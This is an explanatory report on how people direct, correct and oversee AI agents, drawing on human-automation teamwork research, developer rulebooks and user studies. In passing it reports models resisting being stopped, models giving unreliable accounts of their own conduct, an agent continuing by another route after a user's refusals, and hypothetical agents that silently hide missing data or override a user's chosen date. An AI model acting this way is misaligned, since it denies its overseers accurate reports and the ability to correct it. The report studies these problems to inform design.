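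The longer a task runs, the more likely an agent is to fail to follow a correction at least once. If it has a 99% chance of following the correction at each later decision where it applies, and its lapses are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 such decisions without a lapse (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. In a long session, the harness may also summarise earlier parts to save space and leave out the correction.

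The evidence on how well agents retain corrections is indirect. The rotated puzzle piece in the study by Poelitz and colleagues, and the partial fixes that Liu and colleagues observed, suggest that a correction can fail to carry over. But the feedback in both studies came between attempts or in short exchanges, and neither study measured what happens when someone changes an instruction partway through a long job.

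A direct test would give an agent the same requirement at the start of some runs and halfway through others. Any difference in the final results would show how much late direction hurts the work. Testers would also need to check whether the agent corrected what it had already done. An agent told that a dinner has moved from Friday to Thursday can write Thursday in every new email and still leave Friday in the programme.

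A user who can't rely on an agent to remember a correction can sometimes enforce it by restricting what the agent can do. For example, a manager who wants no more invitations to go out can take away the agent's access to her email instead of just telling it to stop.

### What developers promise

Several developers now publish documents that set out how their models should respond to direction. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

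The Spec arranges authority in a chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed a new section on oversight. It requires the model to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and flag any disagreement with people's decisions. Elsewhere, the Spec bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action.

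OpenAI's rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions also matters for redirection. The rule used to be at the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, but it is now a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted this change, although it may make little difference in practice.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, sets limits on the behaviour of the models that Microsoft develops itself (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed this last rule would have given up on AISI's impossible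 task and reported the failure.

These documents describe what the companies want, so they are weak evidence of what the models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Microsoft had not used its draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so current models provide no evidence of whether the code works. Researchers have reported some cases in which models resisted being stopped.

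A published code is still useful because it gives testers something definite to check. If a developer promises that a model will flag disagreement, a tester can give the model information that conflicts with an instruction and record whether it mentions the conflict before it acts.

### Should direction run both ways?

The 2004 article required the parties to be *mutually* directable. OpenAI's and Microsoft's documents give people authority over models but no matching authority to models over people. Whether this contradicts the article depends on what directing someone involves.

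The chapter by Klein and colleagues opens with an exchange in an operating theatre. A senior resident had treated a patient's slow heartbeat, and the heart was now beating too fast. The attending anaesthesiologist, his superior, came back, looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat. The resident replied that it was better than a slow one. The attending learned from this reply what had happened, and the two could start looking for the cause of the original problem. The resident had no authority over the attending, but his reply changed what the attending did next.

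AI agents already direct people in this sense. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for a password or other access it lacked. The user then did something she would not otherwise have done because the agent needed it. People and agents can therefore influence each other, even if people always have the final say.

The two positions differ on who should have the final say. An agent sometimes knows better than its user, as with the online checkout that would have charged customers twice, and a strict rule of obedience would waste what the agent had found. But the user can't always tell when the agent is right, and models in AISI's tests gave unreliable accounts of their own conduct. As long as that is true, the user has good reason to listen to an agent with better information, but little reason to let it overrule her.

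Other people can also limit a user's authority over the machine. An organisation can give Claude Code rules about actions it must never take in auto mode, even when a user in the organisation asks for them. When Claude Code refuses such a request, it is enforcing other people's decision, though the user may feel that the machine has overruled her. She needs to know who made the decision so that she can take up the disagreement with them.

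### Objecting, disobeying and giving way

If people keep the final say, an agent can use what it knows mainly by objecting. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish several kinds of disagreement that call for different responses. The parties should look for evidence if they are uncertain about a fact, and compare their plans if those compete. If their interests conflict, they may have to negotiate. Sometimes people disagree only because they legitimately rank values differently.

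Suppose the events manager tells the agent to book the hall for 14 May, but an email in her inbox says the main speaker will be abroad that day.

An agent that objects tells her about the email before it books anything, asks whether to go ahead, and books 14 May if she says yes. An agent that disobeys books 15 May because it is sure she would prefer that date. Even if it is right, it has taken the decision away from her. The Model Spec passages that Mowshowitz quotes forbid this. They allow the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

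An agent can also fail by giving way too easily. Suppose the manager replies, without looking at the email, that she is certain the speaker is free, and the agent apologises and agrees. She is entitled to choose the date, but her confidence isn't evidence that the speaker is free. The agent should book the hall as she asks and continue to report that, according to the email, the speaker will be away. If she finds a later email saying the speaker has cancelled the trip, the agent should change its mind.

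The Spec has a related rule against telling people what the model thinks they want to hear. An agent that breaks this rule may seem easy to direct because it accepts every correction, but its manager doesn't get the warning that would have helped her direct it well.

An objection is most useful when the agent has information the user seems to lack, and when the next step would be hard to reverse. If she wants a blue cover on the programme and the agent would have chosen green, it should just comply. If she asks for something it isn't allowed to do, it should refuse openly, since a deliberately poor attempt would leave her thinking the work was under way. Many real cases are less clear than these. Mowshowitz criticises the new Spec for relying on examples with obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

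Testers could measure whether an agent objects or gives way by pushing back on it twice, once by simply insisting and once by presenting new evidence. In both cases, the agent should carry out the person's decision if it is permissible, but it should change its account of the facts only in response to the evidence.

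## When should an agent speak up, and what does coordination cost?

Every message an agent sends takes up some of the user's attention, so an agent that reports everything is hard to work with. But an objection helps only if it reaches her in time, and an agent that reports nothing may leave her with a problem she can no longer fix. Four of the ten challenges from 2004 concern this balance: an agent has to make its status obvious, read its partners' signals, help direct attention to what matters, and keep coordination costs down.

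### Silent compensation

Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft with ice forming on its wings. One wing loses more lift than the other, so the aircraft tends to roll. The automation corrects for this and keeps the wings level. As the ice thickens, the automation has to make larger corrections, but nothing shows the crew how large they are, or even that it is making them.

When the automation nears the limit of what it can do, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is badly out of balance, perhaps too late and without knowing what is wrong. This "bumpy transfer of control" had played a part in several incidents and accidents. In a well-coordinated human crew, the pilot at the controls would mention the unusual effort, or a colleague would notice it and ask. But human crews don't always do this. In the fuel-leak simulation, the first officer said he was having no trouble while he was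 struggling to keep the aircraft level.

An AI agent can hide a growing problem in the same way. Suppose an agent compiles a weekly sales report for 20 shops. When one shop's records stop arriving, the agent estimates its figures from the previous month. Over the next few weeks, the same happens with more shops. The report still comes on time and looks the same, until the agent announces that it has too little data to continue. The manager then has to find out which of her past decisions relied on estimates. The agent could have prevented this by adding a sentence about the missing records to the first affected report.

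Klein and colleagues wanted automation to signal when it is having trouble or approaching the limit of its authority. These signals are harder to design than a failure message because the machine has to detect trouble before it fails.

### Why a fixed alarm threshold doesn't work

Designers usually have an agent speak up by sounding an alarm when some measurement crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues thought that the thresholds designers chose would inevitably trigger the alarm too early or too late.

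Suppose the automation normally uses 10% of its available correction. Turbulence pushes this up to 50% for a few seconds at a time, and ice adds two percentage points a minute. An alarm set at 40% will go off in every rough patch, and the crew will learn to ignore it. If the alarm is set at 90%, turbulence won't trigger it, but ice will have been building up for 40 minutes by the time it sounds, and the automation will reach its limit five minutes later. No single threshold works, because using 50% of the available correction is normal in turbulence but worrying in smooth air.

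Fixed rules for AI agents have the same weakness. If a developer tells an agent to report a problem after three failed attempts, it will interrupt the user whenever a website is briefly busy. It will also report too late if the first error message showed that it was working in the wrong customer's account.

Some designers added a sound that played whenever the automation was active, but the people who worked with it usually removed it as a nuisance. Nadine Sarter and her colleagues had more success signaling the automation's activity through touch. Pilots could stay aware of changes without interrupting their other work, and look more closely only when a change seemed unusual. Pilots interpret these cues themselves, using what they know about conditions such as rough air.

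The sales agent could do something similar by showing, next to the total, a small count of the shops whose figures are estimated. A manager who knows that one shop is closed for repairs would ignore a count of one, but she would look into a count of six. Unlike a signal she can feel, the count is noticeable only when she looks at the screen.

### Can the other person be interrupted?

A useful message can still do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. Air traffic controllers have interrupted pilots' checklists to ask for information, and the pilots then left out critical steps. Interruptions like this have contributed to accidents.

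Mission controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center talked with their teams over voice loops, audio channels that other controllers could also hear. Before contacting a colleague who worked on another subsystem, a controller would listen to that colleague's loop to judge how busy she was and how serious her current problem was. The controller could then decide whether the message was important enough to interrupt her. As a result, controllers less often had to leave urgent work to hear about something minor.

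The method depends on being able to observe a colleague's work without adding to it. An AI agent often has much less information. In a chat window, the only evidence may be that the user hasn't replied, which could mean that she is thinking, in a meeting or waiting for the agent to continue. Access to her calendar and screen would help the agent distinguish these cases, but she may reasonably not want to share them.

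### Four coordination costs

Klein and colleagues list four kinds of coordination cost, taken from earlier studies. The examples again use the manager whose agent is organising a conference.

| Cost | What it consists of | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation | Waiting for another party to finish before starting | The agent stops at 6 p.m. to ask for approval of a hotel contract, and the manager sees the request the next morning |
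| Communication | The effort of handing work over | She spends 15 minutes writing instructions and another 10 reading the agent's report |
| Redirection | Work that continues in the old direction after a change of plan | She moves the dinner to Thursday, but the agent sends 40 invitations for Friday before it reads her message |
| Diagnosis | Working out what went wrong when several parties were involved | Two speakers have the wrong time, and she has to check whether her instructions, the agent or the booking website caused it |

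Letting people do other things while an agent works can make it harder for them to follow what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its slowness was a major complaint, so people wanted to do other things while it worked, but they then found it hard to catch up from its long, repetitive record of steps. One participant said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened.

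Adding more parties also adds coordination work. If a 400-metre relay used 24 runners instead of four, each would be less tired, but the extra handoffs would lose more time than the runners gained. The same can happen when someone divides a job among many AI agents, because each one needs instructions and has to pass on its results.

The arrangement with the fewest messages doesn't always take the least effort. Klein and colleagues argued that partners who build common ground can communicate more briefly later, while those who cut back too far on signals are more likely to suffer a breakdown. Skipping a two-minute question about the dinner isn't worthwhile if someone then has to correct 40 invitations.

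### Act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a way to compare these costs in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to add meetings to the user's calendar. For each message, it estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. It then went ahead, asked her or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility, or average value to the user.

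If *u* is the value of an outcome, the expected utilities of acting and waiting are:

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, not wanted)

EU(wait) = *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, not wanted)

Asking has an equation of the same form. Each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the lines cross at the thresholds where the best choice changes.

Suppose the conference agent has to lay out the programme by time or by room, and it thinks the manager wants it by time. If it guesses right, it saves her 10 minutes. If it guesses wrong, she loses 30 minutes fixing the mistake. Asking takes two minutes of her time, but the agent then always produces the right layout. If it waits, she does the job herself and neither gains nor loses time.

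Acting is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30 minutes on average. Asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 minutes, whatever the agent believed beforehand. Acting is better only if 40*p* − 30 > 8, so the agent must be more than 95% sure. If she is busy and the question takes her six minutes, asking is worth only four minutes, and the threshold falls to 85%.

| Probability that the guess is right | Act | Ask (2-minute question) | Ask (6-minute question) | Wait |
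|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 85% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Waiting is never the best choice here, because the manager needs a programme in any case. LookOut's user, however, might not want a meeting at all, and if she answered "no", asking would save her nothing. With the same numbers, asking would be worth 10*p* − 2, so the agent should wait below 20%, ask between 20% and 93%, and act above that. With a six-minute question, it should ask only between 60% and 80%. So when someone is hard to interrupt, an agent should act without asking more often when it is fairly sure and keep quiet more often when it isn't.

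Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before LookOut offered help, so it waited longer before offering. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing the day. This shows that an agent can sometimes avoid choosing between acting and asking by doing a smaller part of the job that is still useful if its guess is wrong.

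### What the rule leaves out

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose the agent is right only 80% of the time when it reports 96% confidence. It will act, which is worth two minutes on average, when asking would have been worth eight. This is a realistic problem because models that estimated their own chances on programming tasks tended to be overconfident.

The 30-minute figure in the example applies only if the manager can repair the programme, and some errors can't be undone. She can't unsend an email that reveals the speakers' home addresses to 200 people. The agent could count such an error as 3,000 minutes, say, but it would then have to be more than 99.9% sure before acting without asking. Few agents could show that their confidence is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so it is safer to require approval for irreversible actions, however confident the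 agent is.

The rule also works only if the person can answer. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision to someone doesn't work if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it. They want agents' decision rules to account for people's availability and whether an action can be reversed. An agent that waits for an answer may also miss the chance to act, for instance if the last hotel rooms sell out.

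Finally, the example treats every question as separate. The twentieth question of the day is probably a greater burden than the first, and the user may answer it less carefully. Horvitz allowed for a burden that changes with the user's attention, but a designer still has to measure it.

### How people respond to proactive assistants

A proactive assistant offers help without being asked, so it has to judge when to step in from what the user is doing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students worked with a programming assistant based on GPT-4. It could step in when a student finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. If the student ignored an offer made during a pause, the assistant waited 30 seconds longer the next time. If the student started a conversation with the assistant, it cancelled any pending action to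 avoid disturbing the student's train of thought.

The researchers acknowledged that an idle user might be thinking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, programmers checked code that an agent had written. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they found and fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. An assistant that treats every pause as a sign of trouble may therefore interrupt people during their most careful work.

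Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied professional developers over five days of their normal work. Their assistant suggested improvements to code at three moments:

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved) a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | n/a |
| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
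| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers were more receptive when they had just finished a piece of work. One compared the offers that followed a rejected edit to advertising. But the offers differed in content as well as timing, because the assistant offered a review after finished work and more help after a rejected edit, when the developer had just turned its help down. To isolate timing, the researchers would have had to offer the same suggestion at different moments.

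Developers also responded faster to proactive suggestions (45 seconds on average) than to ones they had requested (101 seconds). Kuo and colleagues saw this as a sign that the proactive suggestions fitted the developers' thinking. Those suggestions might also have been simpler, or developers might have read them less carefully. Only 27% of the participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

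Timing is harder still in a group, where one message interrupts everyone. *ProACT* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether a group discussion needs help, then stays silent or makes a short contribution. With each of the five models tested, the agent participated better than the same model replying directly. Many of its apparent mistakes occurred where the right moment was unclear. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by collecting conversation participants' judgments of when they would have wanted a particular contribution. It counts several moments as suitable and treats lasting disagreement between participants as real differences in preference, so there may be no moment that suits the whole group.

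### Approval fatigue

Asking for permission works only if the person considers the request. When an agent asks too often, people may start to approve its requests without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they had approved commands without examining them. One said he knew he was doing it and called it a problem of discipline more than awareness.

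*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without approval, since the alternative could be hundreds of requests per session. Another 31 involved requests that didn't tell the user what she was approving. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains, so reading the request carefully doesn't help. We can't tell from these reports how often approvals go wrong, because they don't include the sessions that nobody reported.

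*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

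One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and using private data.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Unnecessary actions approved when asked | Unnecessary actions blocked overall |
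|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, then the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The group that answered all 18 requests approved the least, though it should have approved the most if the number of requests were the whole problem. In that group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They can't simply have been clicking "allow", although Yan didn't measure whether they read each request. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes may also be too few to wear anyone out.

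The standing rules did less than expected because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed the decision. It is less clear why they then approved so much. Some of the participants most opposed to an action had set "never" and so didn't receive the request, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer unnecessary actions overall. Yan also recruited some of this group separately after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The rules also didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

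A developer might want an agent to learn from approvals and stop asking about actions that the user always allows, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one software practitioner refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The study suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Users will have more attention for these if routine actions no longer interrupt them.

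### Do progress reports help people catch errors?

Progress reports are meant to let users supervise an agent without watching it constantly. False reports of success can mislead users, but so can an accurate signal if they read too much into it.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the check didn't cover, so the screen showed a pass. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

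People readily dealt with the failures that the check revealed, but they found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. Frequent use of AI agents didn't improve their results, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

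A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Across all the tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

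More detailed reports don't necessarily help. One Magentic-UI user asked for a pizza, and the agent recorded that it had put three items in the shopping cart. The user believed this, but the cart contained only two. On a harder task, comparing aquarium ticket prices, users and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they did not judge answers correctly meaningfully more often. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. They can read a clear account of sensible steps and not notice that the agent carried out one of them badly.

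Developers often don't read the full record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly made spot checks and relied on rules of thumb, and a small study of engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. A good report would therefore direct people's few checks to where they are most needed. For example, the sales agent could list the shops whose figures it had estimated instead of describing how it added up the other 15.

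Another approach is to involve the user before the work is finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that recorded each decision in the spreadsheet's cells as it worked. Users could see its assumptions and change them before later calculations depended on them. They caught errors that, according to the researchers, a review at the end would have missed. But the user has to follow the work as it happens, so she loses much of the time she hoped to save by delegating it.

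## How are the requirements built into systems, and do results improve?

Since a user can't usefully follow an agent's every step, designers have to decide where a person and a machine most need each other's help. General advice hasn't been enough. Morey, Walli and colleagues observed in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (2023) that forty years of design guidance had had no large-scale impact. Engineers also need a way to turn a principle such as observability into a particular message, button or line of code, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed one in *Coactive Design* (2014). Bradshaw and his co-author Paul Feltovich had also helped write the two 2004 texts.

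### Hard and soft interdependence

Coactive Design begins with what each party can do alone. A party is dependent if it lacks some knowledge, skill, ability or resource that a task requires. Interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to manage their reliance on each other, whether that reliance is necessary or only useful.

Interdependence is called "hard" when the work can't go ahead without help. For example, a robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with a 70-pound crate. Interdependence is called "soft" when the work could go ahead without help, but help would make it faster or more reliable. A colleague gives this kind of help when she mentions that she is running late or that it has started to rain.

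Designers can easily overlook soft interdependence because a system seems to work without it. But people put a lot of effort into it, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reported in *RT4T* (2015). They had 12 people, in teams of various sizes, search rooms in a computer game for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. About 60% of what the players told each other was about their progress or where the blocks were, and they could have finished the game without any of it.

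Accepting help also creates new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog for a safe path needs a way to tell the dog where to go, and a developer who has an agent test her code needs to find out what it tested.

Designers support these relationships through observability, predictability and directability. The other two requirements from 2004 have a smaller place in the method. Agreements made in advance, such as the Basic Compact, are one way to make the parties predictable, and the relationships determine what common ground the parties need. Johnson and colleagues didn't deal directly with coordination costs, but they advised designers to provide just enough of each property for the chosen relationships, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

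### The interdependence analysis table

To find these relationships, designers fill in an interdependence analysis table. They divide the job into steps and list the capacities that each step requires. They then consider each party that might perform the step, with the others in support, and give every party a colour. The colours have different meanings for the two roles:

| Colour | Party performing the step | Party supporting it |
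|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

An orange supporter indicates hard interdependence, and a yellow or green one indicates an opportunity for soft interdependence.

Johnson and colleagues apply the table to a robot that T. W. Fong described in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it was able to drive over one. A person could judge this better from a picture, so the table marks both the robot and the person yellow. To use her help, the system has to let her see the obstacle (observability), reliably ask her before it goes on (predictability) and act on her answer (directability). Fong's system showed her a picture of the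 obstacle and a yes-or-no question on a handheld screen. If she didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

### A table for a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to let an online shop's customers enter discount codes. The shop never allows two discounts on one order, but nobody has written this rule down. The colours here are guesses, and a real team would base them on tests of its own agent.

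| Step | Agent performs | Developer supports | Developer performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Yellow: may not know the shop's rules | Yellow: knows the unwritten rules | Yellow: may not remember how the old code works | Yellow: can search the code and logs |
| Edit the code | Green | Green: can point to similar code | Green | Green: can draft it faster |
| Test the change | Yellow: may test only the cases it thought of | Yellow: can suggest unusual orders | Yellow: may skip cases when she is busy | Yellow: can run hundreds of cases |
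| Deploy it | Orange: can prepare the release but has no password | Orange: must approve it and enter the password | Green | Green: can prepare the release |

If the team decides that the agent will do the work with the developer's support, the requirements follow from the first two columns of colours. The team could leave editing out of the requirements, since the developer's help there would only save some time.

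| Step | What the developer must be able to see | What she must be able to count on | What she must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The rules that the agent has assumed | The agent asks before editing if the project's files leave a rule open | Any assumed rule, before or during the work |
| Test the change | Which cases the agent tested, and the results | The agent reports every failure | The list of cases |
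| Deploy it | Exactly what customers will get | The agent releases nothing without her approval | Whether the release goes ahead, and whether to reverse it |

These requirements are specific enough to build and check. For example, a screen that says only "all tests passed" doesn't meet the requirement for testing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who saw such a result missed most of the hidden defects. A list of the tested cases would at least give the developer a chance to notice that none combined two discounts.

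The hardest requirement is that the agent asks about rules the files leave open. Fong's robot could ask for help because it could tell when it was unsure. An agent without information about the discount rule may not recognise that it needs to ask, like the agents Huang and colleagues tested. The table can show designers where a question would be useful, but it can't ensure that the agent recognises when to ask.

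Johnson and colleagues also tell designers to check the whole table again after every change. Suppose the company gives the agent the password so that it can deploy by itself. The orange cell turns green, and the developer has one fewer task. But she used to look through the change before she entered the password, and sometimes caught a mistake in the testing. That check has now been lost without anyone deciding to remove it, which is an example of the substitution myth in practice.

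### Why a level of automation is not enough

Designers more often begin by choosing a level of automation. The classic scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. Later systems could change levels while running, but their designers still had to decide what to adjust and when. Johnson says in a presentation, also called *Coactive Design*, that the main question in current practice is "what to automate?", or worse, "what can we automate?"

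A level specifies how much the machine does, but not what the parties need from each other during the work. In the discount example, a middle level might require the developer to approve every action. She would get most of the requests during editing, when the agent needs her least, and she still wouldn't learn which cases it had tested. Johnson argues that a more capable machine needs better collaborative skills, because people give it work that affects more of what they do.

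Johnson and colleagues tested what happens when a machine gains autonomy without any added support for working together. In the same block-collecting game, 24 students each played with a software agent at four levels:

1. The student made all the agent's decisions and started all its actions.
2. The agent carried out most actions by itself, but the student made the decisions.
3. The agent also chose which room to search.
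4. The agent made all its own decisions.

The agent never made mistakes at its own task. It reported when it had finished an assignment but volunteered nothing else. As its autonomy rose, the students gave it fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with, but they were less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next.

At the highest level, coordination suffered. The agent and the student spent more time holding blocks of the same colour, although the team needed only one of each, and the agent blocked the student's way into rooms much more often. The students lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at this level. The agent spent far less time waiting for instructions than at the lowest level, but the team didn't finish significantly sooner.

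The effect on speed is less clear than the effect on coordination. Average times were shortest at an intermediate level, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.20). They also point out that 83% of the students had their fastest game below the highest level, but with four levels we would expect 75% by chance alone.

The students significantly preferred the third level, where they said they could anticipate the agent and still had control. At that level, 63% thought their team had performed best, compared with 17% for the fourth. The experiment supports the claim that autonomy can make a partner harder to follow. It doesn't show that better design solves the problem, because no student played with a fully autonomous agent that announced which block it was fetching.

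### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Coactive Design had a much harder trial in June 2013, at the Virtual Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the competition to encourage work on robots that could help after disasters. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, and connect a hose and turn on a valve. The teams attempted five versions of each task without knowing the details in advance. DARPA delayed all communication with the robot by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, which favoured robots that could act alone.

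The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, where Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich worked, accepted some loss on data so that the operator could take part. It came first with 52 of 60 points, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39.

The hose task shows what the method contributed. In the analysis table, the robot was rated red for recognising the hose and for checking its own grip, but the operator could do both if she could see enough. The team therefore had her drag a virtual hose into place on her screen instead of trying to write software to recognise the real one. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk and how to reach. As errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, so the operator could see the problem and drag the virtual hose back. She made 34 such adjustments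 over the five runs.

The team also tried to automate the grasp with a script, a recorded sequence of movements for the robot to replay. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't detect whether it had hold of the hose, and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The team then had the script pause after each step and display the next one. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort and start again. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a step.

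During the competition, the team used about ten scripts in each of the five hose runs. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures by trying again, making adjustments or using another method. The operator used a virtual arm for 99% of the commands that positioned the robot's arms, but three of the five runs would have failed without the option of controlling single joints.

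The win doesn't show how much Coactive Design helped, because the teams also differed in their engineers, software and operators' skill. The winners had also worked hard on a reliable walking algorithm, which had little to do with teamwork. Other teams may have built similar controls without the method, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have done so. A proper test would give several teams the same robot and amount of time, and assign only some of them to use the analysis table.

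The three versions of the script are more informative, because the same team changed one thing at a time. The operator needed to be able to change the next step as well as see it. But the team reported no success rates for the first two versions and was gaining experience throughout, so this is a useful case rather than an experiment.

### Measuring how cooperative a machine seems

A competition score doesn't tell designers how well the people and the machine worked together. In 2011, Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson described eight traits of a good agent for joint activity, which researchers have since turned into a questionnaire:

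| Trait | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Observability | Makes its state and intentions clear |
| Monitorability | Lets others judge its progress, and signals possible problems |
| Communicativeness | Is informative and polite, and takes account of the context |
| Self-assessment | Knows its limits, and balances initiative with a need for guidance |
| Reliability | Is predictable and dependable |
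| Directability | Responds to guidance and authority |
| Selectivity | Concentrates on what matters most |
| Coordination | Manages dependencies and maintains common ground |

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which is based on this list. People rate statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me" from 1 to 6. Attig and colleagues tried the scale in three studies with a total of 409 people.

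In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a partner's hints. Each student played with another person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program that had learned the game by playing with the first program. Human partners averaged 4.1 on the scale, the rule-based program 3.7 and the self-taught program 2.4. The scale therefore separated a partner whose moves people could follow from one they couldn't. The smaller gap between people and the rule-based program is harder to interpret, because the students gave their ratings after the researchers told them who or what the partner had been.

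In the second study, 182 people checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. The versions differed in how much they did unasked and in whether this served the user's goal. One added sources for its corrections, while another simplified the text without being asked. In the third study, 133 electric-car drivers answered questions about Tesla's trip planner. In all three studies, people answered the different statements very consistently, with an average Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

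Because people's answers to all the statements tended to rise and fall together, the scale gives one overall score and can't reliably show designers whether, say, directability is the weak point. The scores also correlated strongly with how competent people thought the partner was (0.74 on average), so the scale may partly measure whether the machine seemed good at the task.

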